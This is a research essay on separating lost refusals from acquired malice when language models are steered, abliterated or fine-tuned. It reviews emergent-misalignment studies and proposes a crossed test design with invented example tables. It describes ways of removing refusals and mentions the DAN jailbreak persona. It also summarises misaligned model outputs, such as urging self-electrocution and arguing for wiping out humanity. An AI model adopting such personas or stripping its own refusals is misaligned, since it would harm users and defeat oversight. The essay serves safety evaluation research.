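The best argument that the edit revealed something already in the model is that the edit contains no cruelty, unlike a villainous prompt or fine-tuning on dark answers, so whatever the model writes must draw on what it had already learned. Pretraining is a plausible source, since it exposes a model to many kinds of character. Anthropic believes that some Claude agents attempted blackmail because they had learned the behaviour in pretraining and post-training had not suppressed it enough to prevent certain situations from bringing it out.

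On the other hand, the edit changes what later layers receive. Those layers learned to work with activations that included a refusal signal, and without it they may behave in ways that no stage of training taught them. Fafuła's models changed their decisions on questions where refusals had not been hiding their answers. Reblitz-Richardson found that removing refusal made Llama worse at moral judgements, so an edited model may do harm because it no longer recognises the harm. Removing refusals also changes the model's character if refusing was part of it.

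The first argument is weaker than it seems. A model trained on thousands of crime novels can write cruelty, and removing its refusals may show only that ability. The edited model's tendency to choose cruelty tells us about the original only if the edit didn't change that tendency. But the argument that the edit creates a new model is also incomplete. The side effects researchers have measured so far are changes in optimism, wording, truthfulness and moral judgement. None of them amounts to fluent cruelty towards someone who asked an innocent question, and if an edited model began to produce that, damage from the edit alone would not explain it well.

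Researchers can get a partial answer by using several comparison models. Base, helpful-only and abliterated versions lack refusals for different reasons, so their side effects should differ. If all three give cruel answers to the same questions, the most likely source is their shared pretraining, although the finished model may have since lost the tendency. If only the abliterated version gives cruel answers, the most likely cause is the edit that removed its refusals.

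Another check is to compare the two models on questions the original already answers. If the edit removed only the refusals, the two should answer these questions alike. Similar answers here make the edited model's answers to the refused questions better evidence of what the original would have written. If the edited model's answers are crueller, the edit has changed more than refusals, and its answers to the refused questions can't be taken as the original's.

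## Fine-tuned models: lost refusals or acquired malice

Fine-tuning on harmful examples can raise a model's trait scores both by weakening its refusals and by teaching it to give harmful answers. For example, a model trained on dangerous medical advice practices answering questions it might have declined and giving answers that hurt people.

The two explanations predict different results on other tests. If fine-tuning only removes refusals, the model should comply with more harmful requests but answer innocent questions much as before, and a model that never refused should hardly change. If fine-tuning makes the model malicious, the model should give cruel answers even to innocent questions, whether or not it refused requests before fine-tuning. It might still refuse many harmful requests.

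### Insecure code and harmful compliance

The best-known case is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task causes misbehaviour far outside it. Jan Betley and colleagues reported it in 2025, and *Nature* published a version in January 2026. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer containing security flaws the user had not asked for. Domingues and colleagues recount that when the fine-tuned model was asked questions unrelated to programming, it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make money fast, and argued for wiping out humanity.

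These users had asked for nothing harmful, so lost refusals can't directly explain the answers. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) notes that neither secure code nor insecure code for teaching purposes had the same effect. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) explains that the teaching version kept the same insecure answers and changed only the users' requests, which now gave a legitimate reason such as testing a security scanner. So practice at writing insecure code is not enough to produce the effect. It seems to matter that the assistant supplies the flaws unasked.

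Betley and colleagues also trained models to comply with harmful requests. These models accepted harmful requests much more often than the insecure-code model did, but gave fewer malicious answers to neutral questions. If lost refusals caused the malicious answers, the models that had lost the most refusals should have given the most of them. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) cites this work as a sign that harmful compliance and emergent misalignment are distinct.

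Training a model to comply seems to leave its recognition of harm largely in place, as Zhao and colleagues also found. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) fine-tuned three models on 300 harmful requests with compliant answers. The models then complied with the great majority of harmful requests, yet probes of their late layers still ranked a random harmful request above a random benign one more than 97% of the time, about as often as before. A model that had lost only its refusals would show this pattern. However, the study trained a new probe for each model, so it shows that the information is still there but not that the model uses it.

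The two kinds of model that Betley and colleagues compared were trained on different material, which could have affected their answers in other ways. The comparison is good evidence that losing refusals isn't enough to cause emergent misalignment, but the insecure-code model may still have lost some refusals, and the ones it kept may have hidden further malice.

### Models with no refusals to lose

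A model without refusals provides a stricter test. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) used a helpful-only version of GPT-4o. OpenAI had filtered safety-related requests and refusals out of the model's post-training data, then rewarded it for answering everything.

The test had 44 prompts, including health questions, requests for ways to make money, and messages such as "hey I feel bored". An answer counted as misaligned if it showed an intent to harm or control humans, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. A wish for more power alone did not count. Before fine-tuning, the helpful-only model scored 7% because of a few narrow failings, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user.

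Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on wrong advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. It became about as misaligned as the safety-trained GPT-4o did after the same training. Correct advice had no such effect. When asked for ten quick ways to make money, a GPT-4o model fine-tuned on bad car advice listed robbing a bank first.

Lost refusals alone don't easily explain this rise. In the formula S = (1 − r) × m, the refusal rate r was already close to zero, so the rise had to come from m, the content of the answers. The helpful-only model's starting score was 7%. If that model is a fair stand-in for GPT-4o without refusals, GPT-4o's refusals can't have been hiding much more misalignment than that on these prompts.

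The result from reinforcement learning is harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues rewarded OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers, and the helpful-only version became substantially more misaligned than the safety-trained one. Safety training may have made malice harder to learn, or the safety-trained model's remaining refusals may have hidden some of it. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model's starting behaviour matters more in reinforcement learning, where the model learns from its own answers. The helpful-only o3-mini also still refused in some areas, so this comparison isolates the effect of safety training less well than the one with GPT-4o.

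"Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to find out what had changed inside GPT-4o. It tested steering with each of the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most after training on wrong advice. Ten were especially effective at producing misalignment in the original GPT-4o, and steering against them reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Steering strength was limited so that no more than 10% of answers were incoherent. The most effective feature, which the paper calls the "toxic persona" feature, was active in every misaligned model examined.

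A toxic persona could still involve a loss of refusal. Some of the misaligned reasoning models named alternative characters in their chains of thought, including "DAN", a persona that users invented to get past refusals. Such a character may combine contempt for rules with malice, and steering the safety-trained GPT-4o toward it could also reduce refusals. But a loss of refusal can't explain why the helpful-only model became misaligned.

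Another result suggests that lost refusals don't explain the misalignment. After a model was trained on insecure code, further training on 200 harmless examples was enough to suppress its misalignment completely. Wang and colleagues found that such examples could work even if they were unrelated to alignment. Domingues and colleagues note that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals, so it would be odd if these examples worked by restoring the model's refusals.

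### EMERGE and its separate refusal count

A misalignment score is easier to interpret alongside a refusal rate for the same answers. Domingues and colleagues report both in EMERGE, a benchmark covering eight open-weight models and thirteen fine-tuning datasets. They fine-tuned each model once on each dataset, for 104 fine-tuned models in total. For twelve of the datasets, they also trained matched controls on the same prompts with good answers.

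The benchmark has 3,202 test items covering eight behaviours. It leaves out items on the subject a model was trained on, so a model trained to give bad medical advice gets no health questions. Two judges score each answer from 0 to 100 or label it a refusal. The benchmark counts only answers that score above 50 for coherence, and classes those that score below 30 for the behaviour as misaligned.

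The behaviours fall into two groups, with different counting rules for refusals:

- For dangerous content, abuse, hostility to humans, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks, a refusal is a good answer and stays in the total.
- For hallucination, sycophancy, deception and discrimination, the judge compares the answer with a reference, and refusals drop out.

Losing refusals can directly raise the misalignment rate in the first group, but in the second group it can only change which answers the rate includes.

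Some behaviours are common even before fine-tuning, so EMERGE measures each change as a share of the room left for the rate to rise:

shift = (new − old) / (1 − old)

If the share of scored answers that are misaligned rises from 10% to 28%, the shift is 0.18/0.9, or 0.2. A rise from 60% to 68% is also a shift of 0.2, because 8 points is a fifth of the 40 that remained. A shift of 0 means no change, and 1 means every scored answer is now misaligned.

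The table shows averages over the thirteen datasets. The third and fourth columns give the plain average of the four behaviour shifts in each group, and the last three columns are in percentage points.

| Model | Overall shift | Refusal is a good answer | Reference answer | Refusal rate | Coherence | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.481 | 0.627 | −6.3 | −23.0 | −6.7 |
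| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.255 | 0.328 | −4.1 | −11.1 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.155 | 0.299 | −2.8 | −26.5 | +1.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.133 | 0.278 | +2.5 | −14.2 | +1.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.136 | 0.271 | +3.8 | −16.7 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.144 | 0.235 | −1.6 | −12.9 | +0.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.036 | 0.113 | +0.9 | −0.9 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.002 | 0.0 | −0.1 | +0.2 |

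Gemma-3-12B is the most useful case because a general loss of refusals can't explain its overall shift of 0.220. Its refusal rate rose by 2.5 percentage points. In every model that changed noticeably, the shift was also larger for the behaviours where refusals drop out.

But an average rise can hide a loss of refusals where they prevent harm. If Gemma's refusals fell by 10 points on each of the four behaviours where refusing is a good answer and rose by 15 points on each of the other four, the average would still rise by 2.5 points. Refusal rates for each behaviour and dataset would show whether this happened, but the main results give only the average.

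The overall shift also depends heavily on deception, which shifted by 0.587 in Gemma-3-12B, while the other seven behaviours averaged about 0.15. Before fine-tuning, the models already counted as deceptive in 46–70% of answers, so the scenarios probably invite deception. From a starting rate of 60%, a shift of 0.587 would bring the rate to about 83%. This is a large change, but it is not the same as starting to lie to people unprompted. Hallucination and sycophancy are even further from malice.

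The matched controls, which were fine-tuned on good answers, had shifts close to zero, so neither the test prompts nor fine-tuning in general can explain the results. But the controls can't separate lost refusals from malice, because training on harmful answers could cause both, and the controls have neither.

Coherence is another possible confound. It fell by 14.2 points in Gemma-3-12B, and the rates include only coherent answers, so the rates before and after fine-tuning cover somewhat different answers. Lost ability is a bigger concern for Ministral, which had the largest shift but also dropped 6.7 points on tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction following. Some of its wrong answers may be mistakes rather than signs of malice. Lost ability is a less likely explanation for Gemma-3-12B, which did slightly better on those tests after fine-tuning.

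The near-zero result for Qwen3.8-27B may reflect the fine-tuning method rather than the model's resistance to malice. Three quarters of the model's layers use a different architecture, and the method changed only part of each of those layers.

Domingues and colleagues also gave the fine-tuned models the eight questions that most studies take from Betley and colleagues. Training on insecure code produced an average misalignment rate of 0.00 on these questions across the eight models, although it shifted discrimination by 0.18. So the original effect doesn't appear reliably in other models, at least after a single pass through the data at a low learning rate.

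### Removing refusals in one area

If lost refusals and malice are linked, training a model to refuse less might also make it malicious, even without any harmful examples. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025) collected requests in one area that a model refused, along with its refusals, and trained the model to make those refusals less likely. The training included no harmful answers.

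They did this for cybersecurity and, separately, for a category they call safety. The table shows refusal rates in percent.

| Area | Mistral-7B, original | After cybersecurity | After safety | Qwen2.5-7B, original | After cybersecurity | After safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 67.0 | 6.0 | 10.0 | 93.0 | 10.0 | 13.0 |
| Safety | 94.0 | 64.0 | 36.6 | 98.0 | 91.0 | 18.3 |
| Bias | 96.5 | 94.5 | 39.5 | 100.0 | 94.5 | 62.0 |
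| Toxicity | 100.0 | 99.0 | 96.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 71.0 |
| Medical and legal | 45.8 | 39.6 | 16.7 | 41.7 | 41.7 | 33.3 |
| Privacy | 28.0 | 28.0 | 9.5 | 32.0 | 32.0 | 25.0 |
| Sensitive content | 22.8 | 23.7 | 16.7 | 35.0 | 24.6 | 7.0 |

Removing cybersecurity refusals had fairly little effect on other areas, apart from a 30-point drop in Mistral's safety refusals, while removing safety refusals affected almost every area. Mushtaq and colleagues found that safety requests overlapped broadly with the other areas in Mistral's early layers, which may explain the difference. The safety category may also be broad, since its prompts came from several general benchmarks.

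Mushtaq and colleagues call this spread emergent misalignment, but they measured it only as a fall in refusals. Their results fit the lost-refusal account well and don't show whether the models also acquired malice.

The same models could provide that test, because they lost many refusals without training on a harmful answer. Malicious answers to neutral questions would be strong evidence of a link between losing refusals and emergent misalignment. Harmless answers would suggest that emergent misalignment needs harmful content in the training data. The experiments give one hint that the two have different causes. Fine-tuning on compliant answers produced a similar spread to unlearning refusals, with Mistral's bias refusals falling to 45.0% after fine-tuning and 39.5% after unlearning. Harmful content therefore seems to add little to the loss of refusals, whereas the controls for insecure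 code suggest that emergent misalignment depends on what the answers imply about the assistant.

### Weights that produce harm

Orgad and colleagues looked for a link inside the model's weights. They collected answers to harmful requests from models whose refusals they had bypassed, then estimated how much each weight W helped to produce those answers:

importance = W × ∂L/∂W

Orgad and colleagues measured the model's loss on harmful answers, which is low when the model finds those answers likely. They then multiplied each weight by the gradient of the loss with respect to that weight, to estimate how the loss would change if the weight were zero. When the product is negative, removing the weight should raise the loss, so the weight helps to produce the harmful answer. They set the weights that contributed most to harmful answers to zero, except those that mattered for ordinary tasks.

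Removing about 0.0005–0.001% of the weights greatly reduced harmful answers. Weights found using only malware requests also mattered for hate speech and instructions for physical harm, so different kinds of harmful output depend partly on the same weights.

That machinery is largely separate from refusal. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the harmful-output weights cut the harmfulness score from 0.55 to 0.04 (out of 1) when the researchers started the answer for the model. The model's refusal rate also rose from 85% to 99%. Removing refusal weights instead cut refusals to 11% or less and left the model able to produce harmful output. However, the first edit made Llama label 32% of benign requests harmful, up from 2%, so it partly impaired the model's judgement of harm.

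If emergent misalignment is just what a model outputs once its refusals are gone, it should depend heavily on these harmful-output weights. To test this, Orgad and colleagues removed those weights before fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports. Misalignment fell only in some cases. Removing a different set of weights, identified from the narrow training data, reduced misalignment much more, and the effect often carried over from one subject to another. The models still learned the narrow task.

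This counts against a close link, but the test has a weakness. Fine-tuning on 30 harmful examples largely restored the ability the model lost when the harmful-output weights were removed, so training on bad advice might have restored it too. Still, the same training did not restore most of the misalignment when the researchers removed the other set of weights, so fine-tuning doesn't reverse every such edit.

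### Weaker refusal features and stronger villains

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found signs of both lost refusals and acquired malice in the same models. They fine-tuned four open-weight models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, and 16.7–35.0% of answers to the eight standard questions were misaligned. After training on good advice, the rate was at most 0.42%. Compared with the models trained on good advice, those trained on harmful advice had stronger internal features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play, and weaker ones for refusal, crisis response, empathy and the assistant's identity.

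Steering gives some idea of which changes matter. Steering with the strongest feature, in Gemma 3 27B, made 62.1% of answers misaligned, more than any of the fine-tuning did. This feature activates on prompts that try to put an assistant into an "uncensored" or "evil" mode, so it combines a lack of restraint with cruelty. But two features that raised misalignment to about 35% in Gemma 2 9B, one for grandiose declarations of power and one for moralising about gender, have no obvious connection to refusal. Random features from the same pool produced average misalignment of 0.2% or less.

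Strengthening the weakened features also reduced misalignment. In Llama-3.1-8B, a feature for claims about the assistant's role cut misalignment after medical training from 22.9% to 1.7%. In Qwen2.5-7B, a feature for safety and consent warnings cut it from 20.7% to 2.5%. Extra refusals could account for some of these drops. Vetter and colleagues wrote a separate judge prompt that rates how far an answer refuses, but they report the steering results only as rates of misalignment and incoherence. In Gemma 2, a feature for polite expressions of uncertainty cut misalignment from 27.5% to 1.3%, so the cause may not be refusal specifically.

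Vetter and colleagues also searched a million web documents for those that strongly activated the harmful features, and found text about villains, domination and abuse. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause misalignment, even after another model had reformatted them as answers. New question-and-answer pairs on the same themes were more effective, with a misalignment rate of up to 10.8%. One interpretation they offer is that fine-tuning connects a character from pretraining to the assistant's role. That would change how the model presents itself, and the change could include losing the assistant's habit of refusing.

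### Erosion, similarity and stronger evidence

The helpful-only GPT-4o had no refusals to lose, but OpenAI had still trained it to be a useful assistant, and it could lose that training. Giordani argues that training on insecure code erodes earlier alignment training in general and lets the base model's behaviour return. When Giordani gave three versions of a Qwen model an answer about wanting to kill dangerous humans, the base and insecure-code versions both assigned it a much higher probability than the ordinary chat version did. This is suggestive, but a base model gives some probability to every kind of text, and assigning a higher probability to a supplied answer doesn't show that a model would generate it on its own.

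Erosion does explain why models can give misaligned answers after training on data that teaches neither malice nor compliance with harmful requests. In *Position*, a Llama-3.1-8B model trained only on unpopular aesthetic preferences had a misalignment rate of 5.88%, and training on answers with scatological themes gave 4.52%. These rates are about a fifth of what Vetter and colleagues found in the same model after harmful training, though the two studies scored answers differently. Some of what looks like acquired malice may therefore come from any sufficiently odd fine-tuning.

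It is less convincing that fine-tuning simply returns a model to its base state. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) fine-tuned four models that had different pretraining, including one whose pretraining data contained extra examples of well-behaved AI. All four became misaligned and gave comparably extreme answers. If fine-tuning had only revealed dispositions left from pretraining, the model pretrained on the extra examples should have been less misaligned than the others.

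Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute the persona account in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They found that a model's answers tended to be more evil the closer the prompt was to the training data in the base model's representation. The average rank correlation between distance and evil was −0.73 over twelve combinations of model and dataset. They also found no general misalignment direction that worked across different fine-tuned models, and they conclude that the effect differs from a change of persona. This conflicts with the account from Wang and colleagues, whose ten features worked in several misaligned models, although all of those were versions of GPT-4o. If Li, Dai and colleagues are right, the malicious answers are real but don't amount to a stable disposition, because they weaken as questions become less like the training data.

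The lost-refusal account alone predicts the spread of lost refusals that Mushtaq and colleagues saw, and the behaviour of models trained to comply. It can't explain why helpful-only GPT-4o became misaligned, or why a model would answer an innocent question cruelly. Acquired malice explains both, and is compatible with Gemma-3-12B refusing slightly more often. But it doesn't explain why unusual tastes should cause misalignment, or why removing refusals in one area should reduce them in another. Both processes probably occur, in proportions that depend on the training data.

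The order in which a model loses refusals and acquires malice during training might help to separate the two. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found that models learn the narrow task before they become misaligned. In one case, stopping at step 8 instead of step 40 preserved both the new skill and the good behaviour. A researcher could count refusals at the same checkpoints used to measure misalignment. If refusals collapsed early and cruel answers to neutral questions appeared only much later, the lost refusals would probably not be the direct cause of the cruelty.

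*Position* asks researchers to separate evidence of what a model does, what effects its behaviour has, and why it behaves that way. Malicious answers to neutral questions are evidence of what the model does, while the claim that fine-tuning gave it a malicious disposition is about why it behaves that way. Steering and pruning come closer to supporting that claim because they change the model's internals, but they would be more convincing if a refusal rate were reported with every misalignment rate. Scoring also needs to be consistent, because when *Position* rescored identical answers, the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending on the judge and on whether answers exactly at the threshold counted.

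## A full test in order, with a worked example

Suppose a researcher steers a chat model with an "evil" vector, and the share of malicious answers rises from 4% to 16%. They can test whether the vector made the model more malicious or mostly stopped it from refusing.

### Trait, questions and labels

The researcher should first write down what counts as the trait, before seeing any steered answers. In this example, an answer is malicious only if it recommends or threatens harm that the question didn't ask for.

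They then write 300 neutral questions, which the model normally answers, and 300 refusable ones, which it often declines even though they don't ask for harm. The refusable questions touch on subjects such as revenge, power or other people's secrets. The difference between the two kinds can be small. One prompt from Moskvoretskii and colleagues describes a person who discovers a flaw in a system and thinks about the implications. Another starts with Alex having to get revenge on someone. The steered model continued both with malice, but only the first would belong in a neutral set, because the second already suggests cruelty. They can check the neutral set by asking the unsteered model each question ten times and dropping any that it refuses even once.

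The two sets should also cover similar subjects. Gilg and colleagues had a language model rewrite each harmful task as a harmless one on the same topic, and kept a pair only if at least two of three judge models accepted both labels. They also labelled 30 of these prompts by hand and agreed with the existing label on 29.

Every answer gets one of the four labels described earlier: refused, harmless, harmful or incoherent. The judge should not be told which answers came from a steered model. Deflections, where the model changes the subject instead of declining outright, need their own labelling rule. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) disabled a set of internal features in Gemma-2-9B and asked the model about itself. A search for refusal phrases showed refusals falling from 100% to 35%. But a judge model's labels showed formal refusals falling only from 65% to 40% and deflections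 rising from 35% to 50%, so the model still avoided 90% of the questions.

### Three kinds of vector at matched strength

The researcher steers with the trait vector, with random vectors, and with a refusal-only vector, which is the refusal direction with its sign reversed.

Random vectors should shift the activations as far as the trait vector does. Zhong and Li rescaled their vectors to a common length for this reason. Gilg and colleagues set the strength as a fraction of the average size of the activations, and *The Rogue Scalpel* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) does the same. In a 2026 revision of that paper, random vectors cause harmful compliance at a rate of 1–13%, lower than the range quoted earlier.

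The test needs several random vectors because their effects vary. With 20, a trait vector that was no different from a random one would have a 1 in 21 chance of producing the largest rise.

The researcher should adjust the strength of the refusal-only vector until it lowers refusals by as much as the trait vector does, rather than giving the two vectors equal length. At equal length, the refusal-only vector would probably remove far more refusals. Suppose the trait vector cuts refusals from 80% to 20% and produces 16% malicious answers. If a refusal-only vector that also cuts refusals to 20% produces 15% malicious answers, the rest of the trait vector has added almost nothing, only one percentage point.

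Sometimes no setting makes the two conditions match. Tang and colleagues could not compare two ways of steering at equal trait scores, because one started from models that scored 4–34% and the other from fine-tuned models that scored 89–100%. In a malice test, the researcher can try several strengths of each vector, plot the malicious share against the refusal rate, and compare the curves over the range of refusal rates that both cover.

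The standard refusal direction may also be the wrong one to use. In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (2026) learned directions to remove from steering vectors, aiming to restore refusals while keeping the vectors' intended effects. In Qwen2.5-7B, steering had raised the average attack success rate from 24.5% to 35.0%. Removing the standard refusal direction from the vectors lowered the rate only to 33.6%, while removing the learned directions lowered it to 15.7%. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering had raised the rate from 1.5% to 12.5%. Removing the standard direction lowered it to 10.8%, and removing the learned directions lowered it to 2.3%.

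These results suggest that a vector's effect on refusal can largely be separated from its intended effect, at least for the three traits tested (corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness). A learned direction could therefore be a better control. But the search also rewards extra refusals, which is probably why the Qwen result ended below the unsteered rate. For a malice test, the correction should only return refusals to their original level.

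### Crossing steering with refusal removal

Next, the researcher repeats the test on a version of the model whose refusals have been removed, and checks that this version rarely refuses. This gives four conditions: steering off or on, with refusals normal or removed. The researcher uses the same 300 refusable questions and the same neutral questions in all four.

Deleting the refusal direction from the activations after steering also deletes part of the trait vector, so the two versions of the model are no longer steered the same way. An abliterated or helpful-only model avoids this problem, although it may differ from the original in other ways.

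The table shows the percentage of malicious answers in three invented cases. Each case starts with the same rise from 4% to 16%. The neutral figures are the same whether refusals are normal or removed.

| Case | Normal refusals, off | Normal refusals, on | Refusals removed, off | Refusals removed, on | Neutral questions, off | Neutral questions, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 16 | 15 | 17 | 1 | 1 |
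| B | 4 | 16 | 5 | 30 | 1 | 14 |
| Mixed | 4 | 16 | 11 | 19 | 1 | 5 |

In Case A, the unsteered model gives 15% malicious answers once its refusals are gone, so losing refusals is enough to produce nearly the whole rise. The trait effect, meaning the change when steering is turned on, is 12 points with normal refusals and 2 points without them. The difference is 10 points. If p is the malicious share in a cell, and the four cells are independent samples, the standard error of this difference is

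√[(0.04 × 0.96 + 0.16 × 0.84 + 0.15 × 0.85 + 0.17 × 0.83) / 300] ≈ 0.038

where each product is p(1 − p) for one cell. That is 3.8 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.5 to 17.5 points. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, and most of the original rise came from lost refusals.

The vector may still contain some malice. The remaining 2-point effect has a standard error of 3.0, so the true effect could be as large as 8 points. The neutral questions set a tighter limit. Only 3 of the 300 answers are malicious with steering off or on, which makes a rise of more than about 2 points on such questions unlikely.

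Case B leads to the opposite conclusion. Removing refusals barely changes the unsteered model's share of malicious answers, so few of its refusals were replacing malicious answers. With refusals removed, steering raises that share by 25 points, compared with 12 when the model could still refuse. On neutral questions, malicious answers rise from 3 to 42 out of 300. The vector therefore makes the model give malicious answers even when the question doesn't ask for them, and the original test understated the effect because the steered model refused some questions it would otherwise have answered maliciously.

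In the mixed case, removing refusals raises the unsteered share by 7 points, and steering then still adds 8 points, with a standard error of 2.9. Neutral questions show a small but clear rise. Lost refusals and malice therefore both seem to contribute, but the data don't show how much of the original 12 points came from each, because the trait effect's drop from 12 to 8 points is about the size of the drop's standard error.

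The answer also depends on whether the effect is measured in percentage points or in odds. Steering multiplies the odds of a malicious answer by 4.6 with normal refusals and by 1.9 without them, a difference larger than chance would usually produce. The researcher should therefore choose the scale in advance. Four times as many questions would halve the standard errors.

Treating the four cells as independent is a simplification, because they share the same questions. A better method is to resample whole questions, keeping each question's answers in all four cells together, and recalculate the difference each time. This also works when the researcher collects several answers per question.

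Gilg and colleagues came fairly close to this design, but they crossed steering with an evil persona prompt instead of with refusal removal. The unsteered model sometimes refused the evil role, so the experiment also needed a run with the same persona prompt, refusals removed, and no steering. If the evil rating in that run were about as high as the steered model's, lost refusals would explain most of the rise under steering.

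### Why a later correction can't replace the extra cells

Correcting for refusals statistically is not a reliable substitute for the second model, because it can give the same result in Case A, where that result is roughly right, and in Case B, where it is badly wrong. Suppose the refusal rate falls from 80% to 20% in both cases. As in the earlier 100-prompt example, dropping the refusals gives a rate of 20% before and after steering, so the trait effect disappears.

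With normal refusals, the two cases have the same malicious shares and the same refusal rates, so any correction that uses only those numbers must give the same result for both. Testing more steering strengths may not help either. If the malicious share is 8% when refusals are at 60%, and 12% when they are at 40%, a regression will attribute the whole rise to the drop in refusals. But the data would look the same if a stronger harmful disposition were making the model refuse less.

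Adjusting for refusals is risky because steering itself changes the refusal rate. If malice makes a model less willing to refuse, the adjustment removes part of the effect that the researcher wants to measure. Even if malice doesn't do this, the questions that the model answers only after steering may be more provocative than the ones it answered before. It is safer to adjust for things that steering can't change, such as a question's topic or length.

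The correction also depends on which benchmark is used to measure the refusal rate. In the sycophancy experiments by Tang and colleagues, even whether refusals appeared to have weakened depended on the benchmark.

### What each control leaves open

| Control | What it tests | What it can't rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral questions | Whether malice appears with nothing to refuse | Weaker restraint in ordinary answers, or a model playing a villain |
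| Random vectors | Whether any push of this size has the effect | Refusal content in the trait vector |
| Refusal-only vector | Whether losing refusals is enough | Refusal mechanisms that this vector misses |
| Model with refusals removed | Whether steering still works with no refusals to lose | Side effects of the removal |

Two interventions can also interfere with each other. Zeng and colleagues steered with pairs of trait vectors and found that some pairs partly cancelled. Similar interference might explain a small trait effect after refusal removal. In Case A, the neutral questions are evidence against this explanation, because steering had no effect on them even when refusals were normal.

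Passing every check would not show that the model relies on the trait vector when it isn't being steered. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu found this gap with sycophancy.

The layout is the same for a fine-tuned model, except that fine-tuning replaces steering and a model trained on good answers to the same prompts replaces the random vectors.

### Refusal as a trait in its own right

The crossed test concerns one model. To find out whether a malice score means the same thing across many models, researchers can use a multitrait-multimethod matrix, a table of correlations between at least two traits, each measured by at least two methods. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) proposed it for psychological tests. Any score partly reflects the trait and partly the method, and researchers can't separate the two with only one method.

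Suppose a researcher measures malice and refusal in 100 models, first with written answers and then with multiple-choice questions that include an option to decline. These invented correlations show what a sound test and a contaminated one might look like.

| Pair of scores | What they share | Sound test | Contaminated test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malice (written) and malice (choice) | Trait | 0.60 | 0.25 |
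| Refusal (written) and refusal (choice) | Trait | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Malice (written) and refusal (written) | Method | −0.25 | −0.80 |
| Malice (choice) and refusal (choice) | Method | −0.15 | −0.20 |
| Malice (written) and refusal (choice) | Neither | −0.10 | −0.55 |
| Malice (choice) and refusal (written) | Neither | −0.10 | −0.15 |

Two measures of the same trait should correlate more strongly than measures of different traits, even when the measures of different traits use the same method. The sound test meets this standard. In the contaminated test, the written malice score mostly ranks models by how seldom they refuse. It correlates much more strongly with refusal than with the multiple-choice malice score, and even the multiple-choice refusal score predicts it better than the multiple-choice malice score does.

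Tests of people often fail this standard too. Campbell and Fiske reanalysed 1934 data on schoolchildren in which classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74. The ratings of courtesy correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy.

The matrix should include refusal as a trait because researchers disagree about whether it is a nuisance or part of a model's character. Campbell and Fiske note that a response habit one tester wants to remove may be a trait another wants to measure. A moderate negative correlation between malice and refusal therefore doesn't discredit the malice score, since a kind model may have good reason to refuse. The score is suspect only if it shares little with other measures of malice once refusal is accounted for.

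The methods need to differ in more than wording. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) built such a matrix from personality questionnaires, and *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) proposes varying the prompt by paraphrase, translation and persona. A tendency to refuse could affect all of these in much the same way. Comparing written advice with choices in a task where the model can't decline would be more useful for measuring malice.

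The refusal measure also has to vary between models. Stewart and colleagues found that models passed 92–94% of the items on average in three of the four refusal datasets they considered. Scores that are nearly the same can't correlate strongly with anything. Even a good result separates malice only from the traits in the matrix, so a tendency to agree or to follow instructions could still be affecting the score.

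If the two malice measures disagree, one or both may be poor. Campbell and Fiske add that the trait may not be a single thing. A model that writes cruel advice may not choose cruel actions, in which case "malice" would need to be split in two.

### Models that can't be steered

Outside researchers can't add vectors to a closed model or edit its weights, but they can still ask neutral and refusable questions and record all four outcomes. They can compare system prompts or released versions of the model instead of using the trait vector. They should ask each question several times and report bounds that cover the different ways the model could have answered the questions it refused.

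Changing the answer format is a rough substitute for removing refusals. The researcher asks each question the model might refuse twice, once in open form and once with an instruction to choose a letter. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* found that removing the refusal direction from open-weight models lowered refusals in open answers but hardly changed the probability of choosing the correct letter. So the letter format may largely bypass refusal. However, those questions tested hazardous knowledge rather than malice.

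A closed service may also block answers with a separate filter, which the researcher could mistake for a refusal by the model. Unless the developer provides a helpful-only version, it is safest to draw conclusions only about how the service behaves on these questions, not about the model's disposition.

### What to report, and how to read a paper that doesn't

A report on a trait score should disclose:

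- the definition of the trait and the judge's full instructions, including how it scores refusals
- the questions, marked as neutral or refusable
- the number of refused, harmless, harmful and incoherent answers in every condition
- the layer, length and strength of each vector, how the researcher matched them, and the number of random vectors
- how the researcher removed refusals, how many remained, and what else changed
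- confidence intervals, the number of repeated runs, and any settings or thresholds chosen after seeing results

The EMERGE benchmark is a good example of how to do much of this. Domingues and colleagues also test other thresholds and state that their intervals don't cover variation between training runs.

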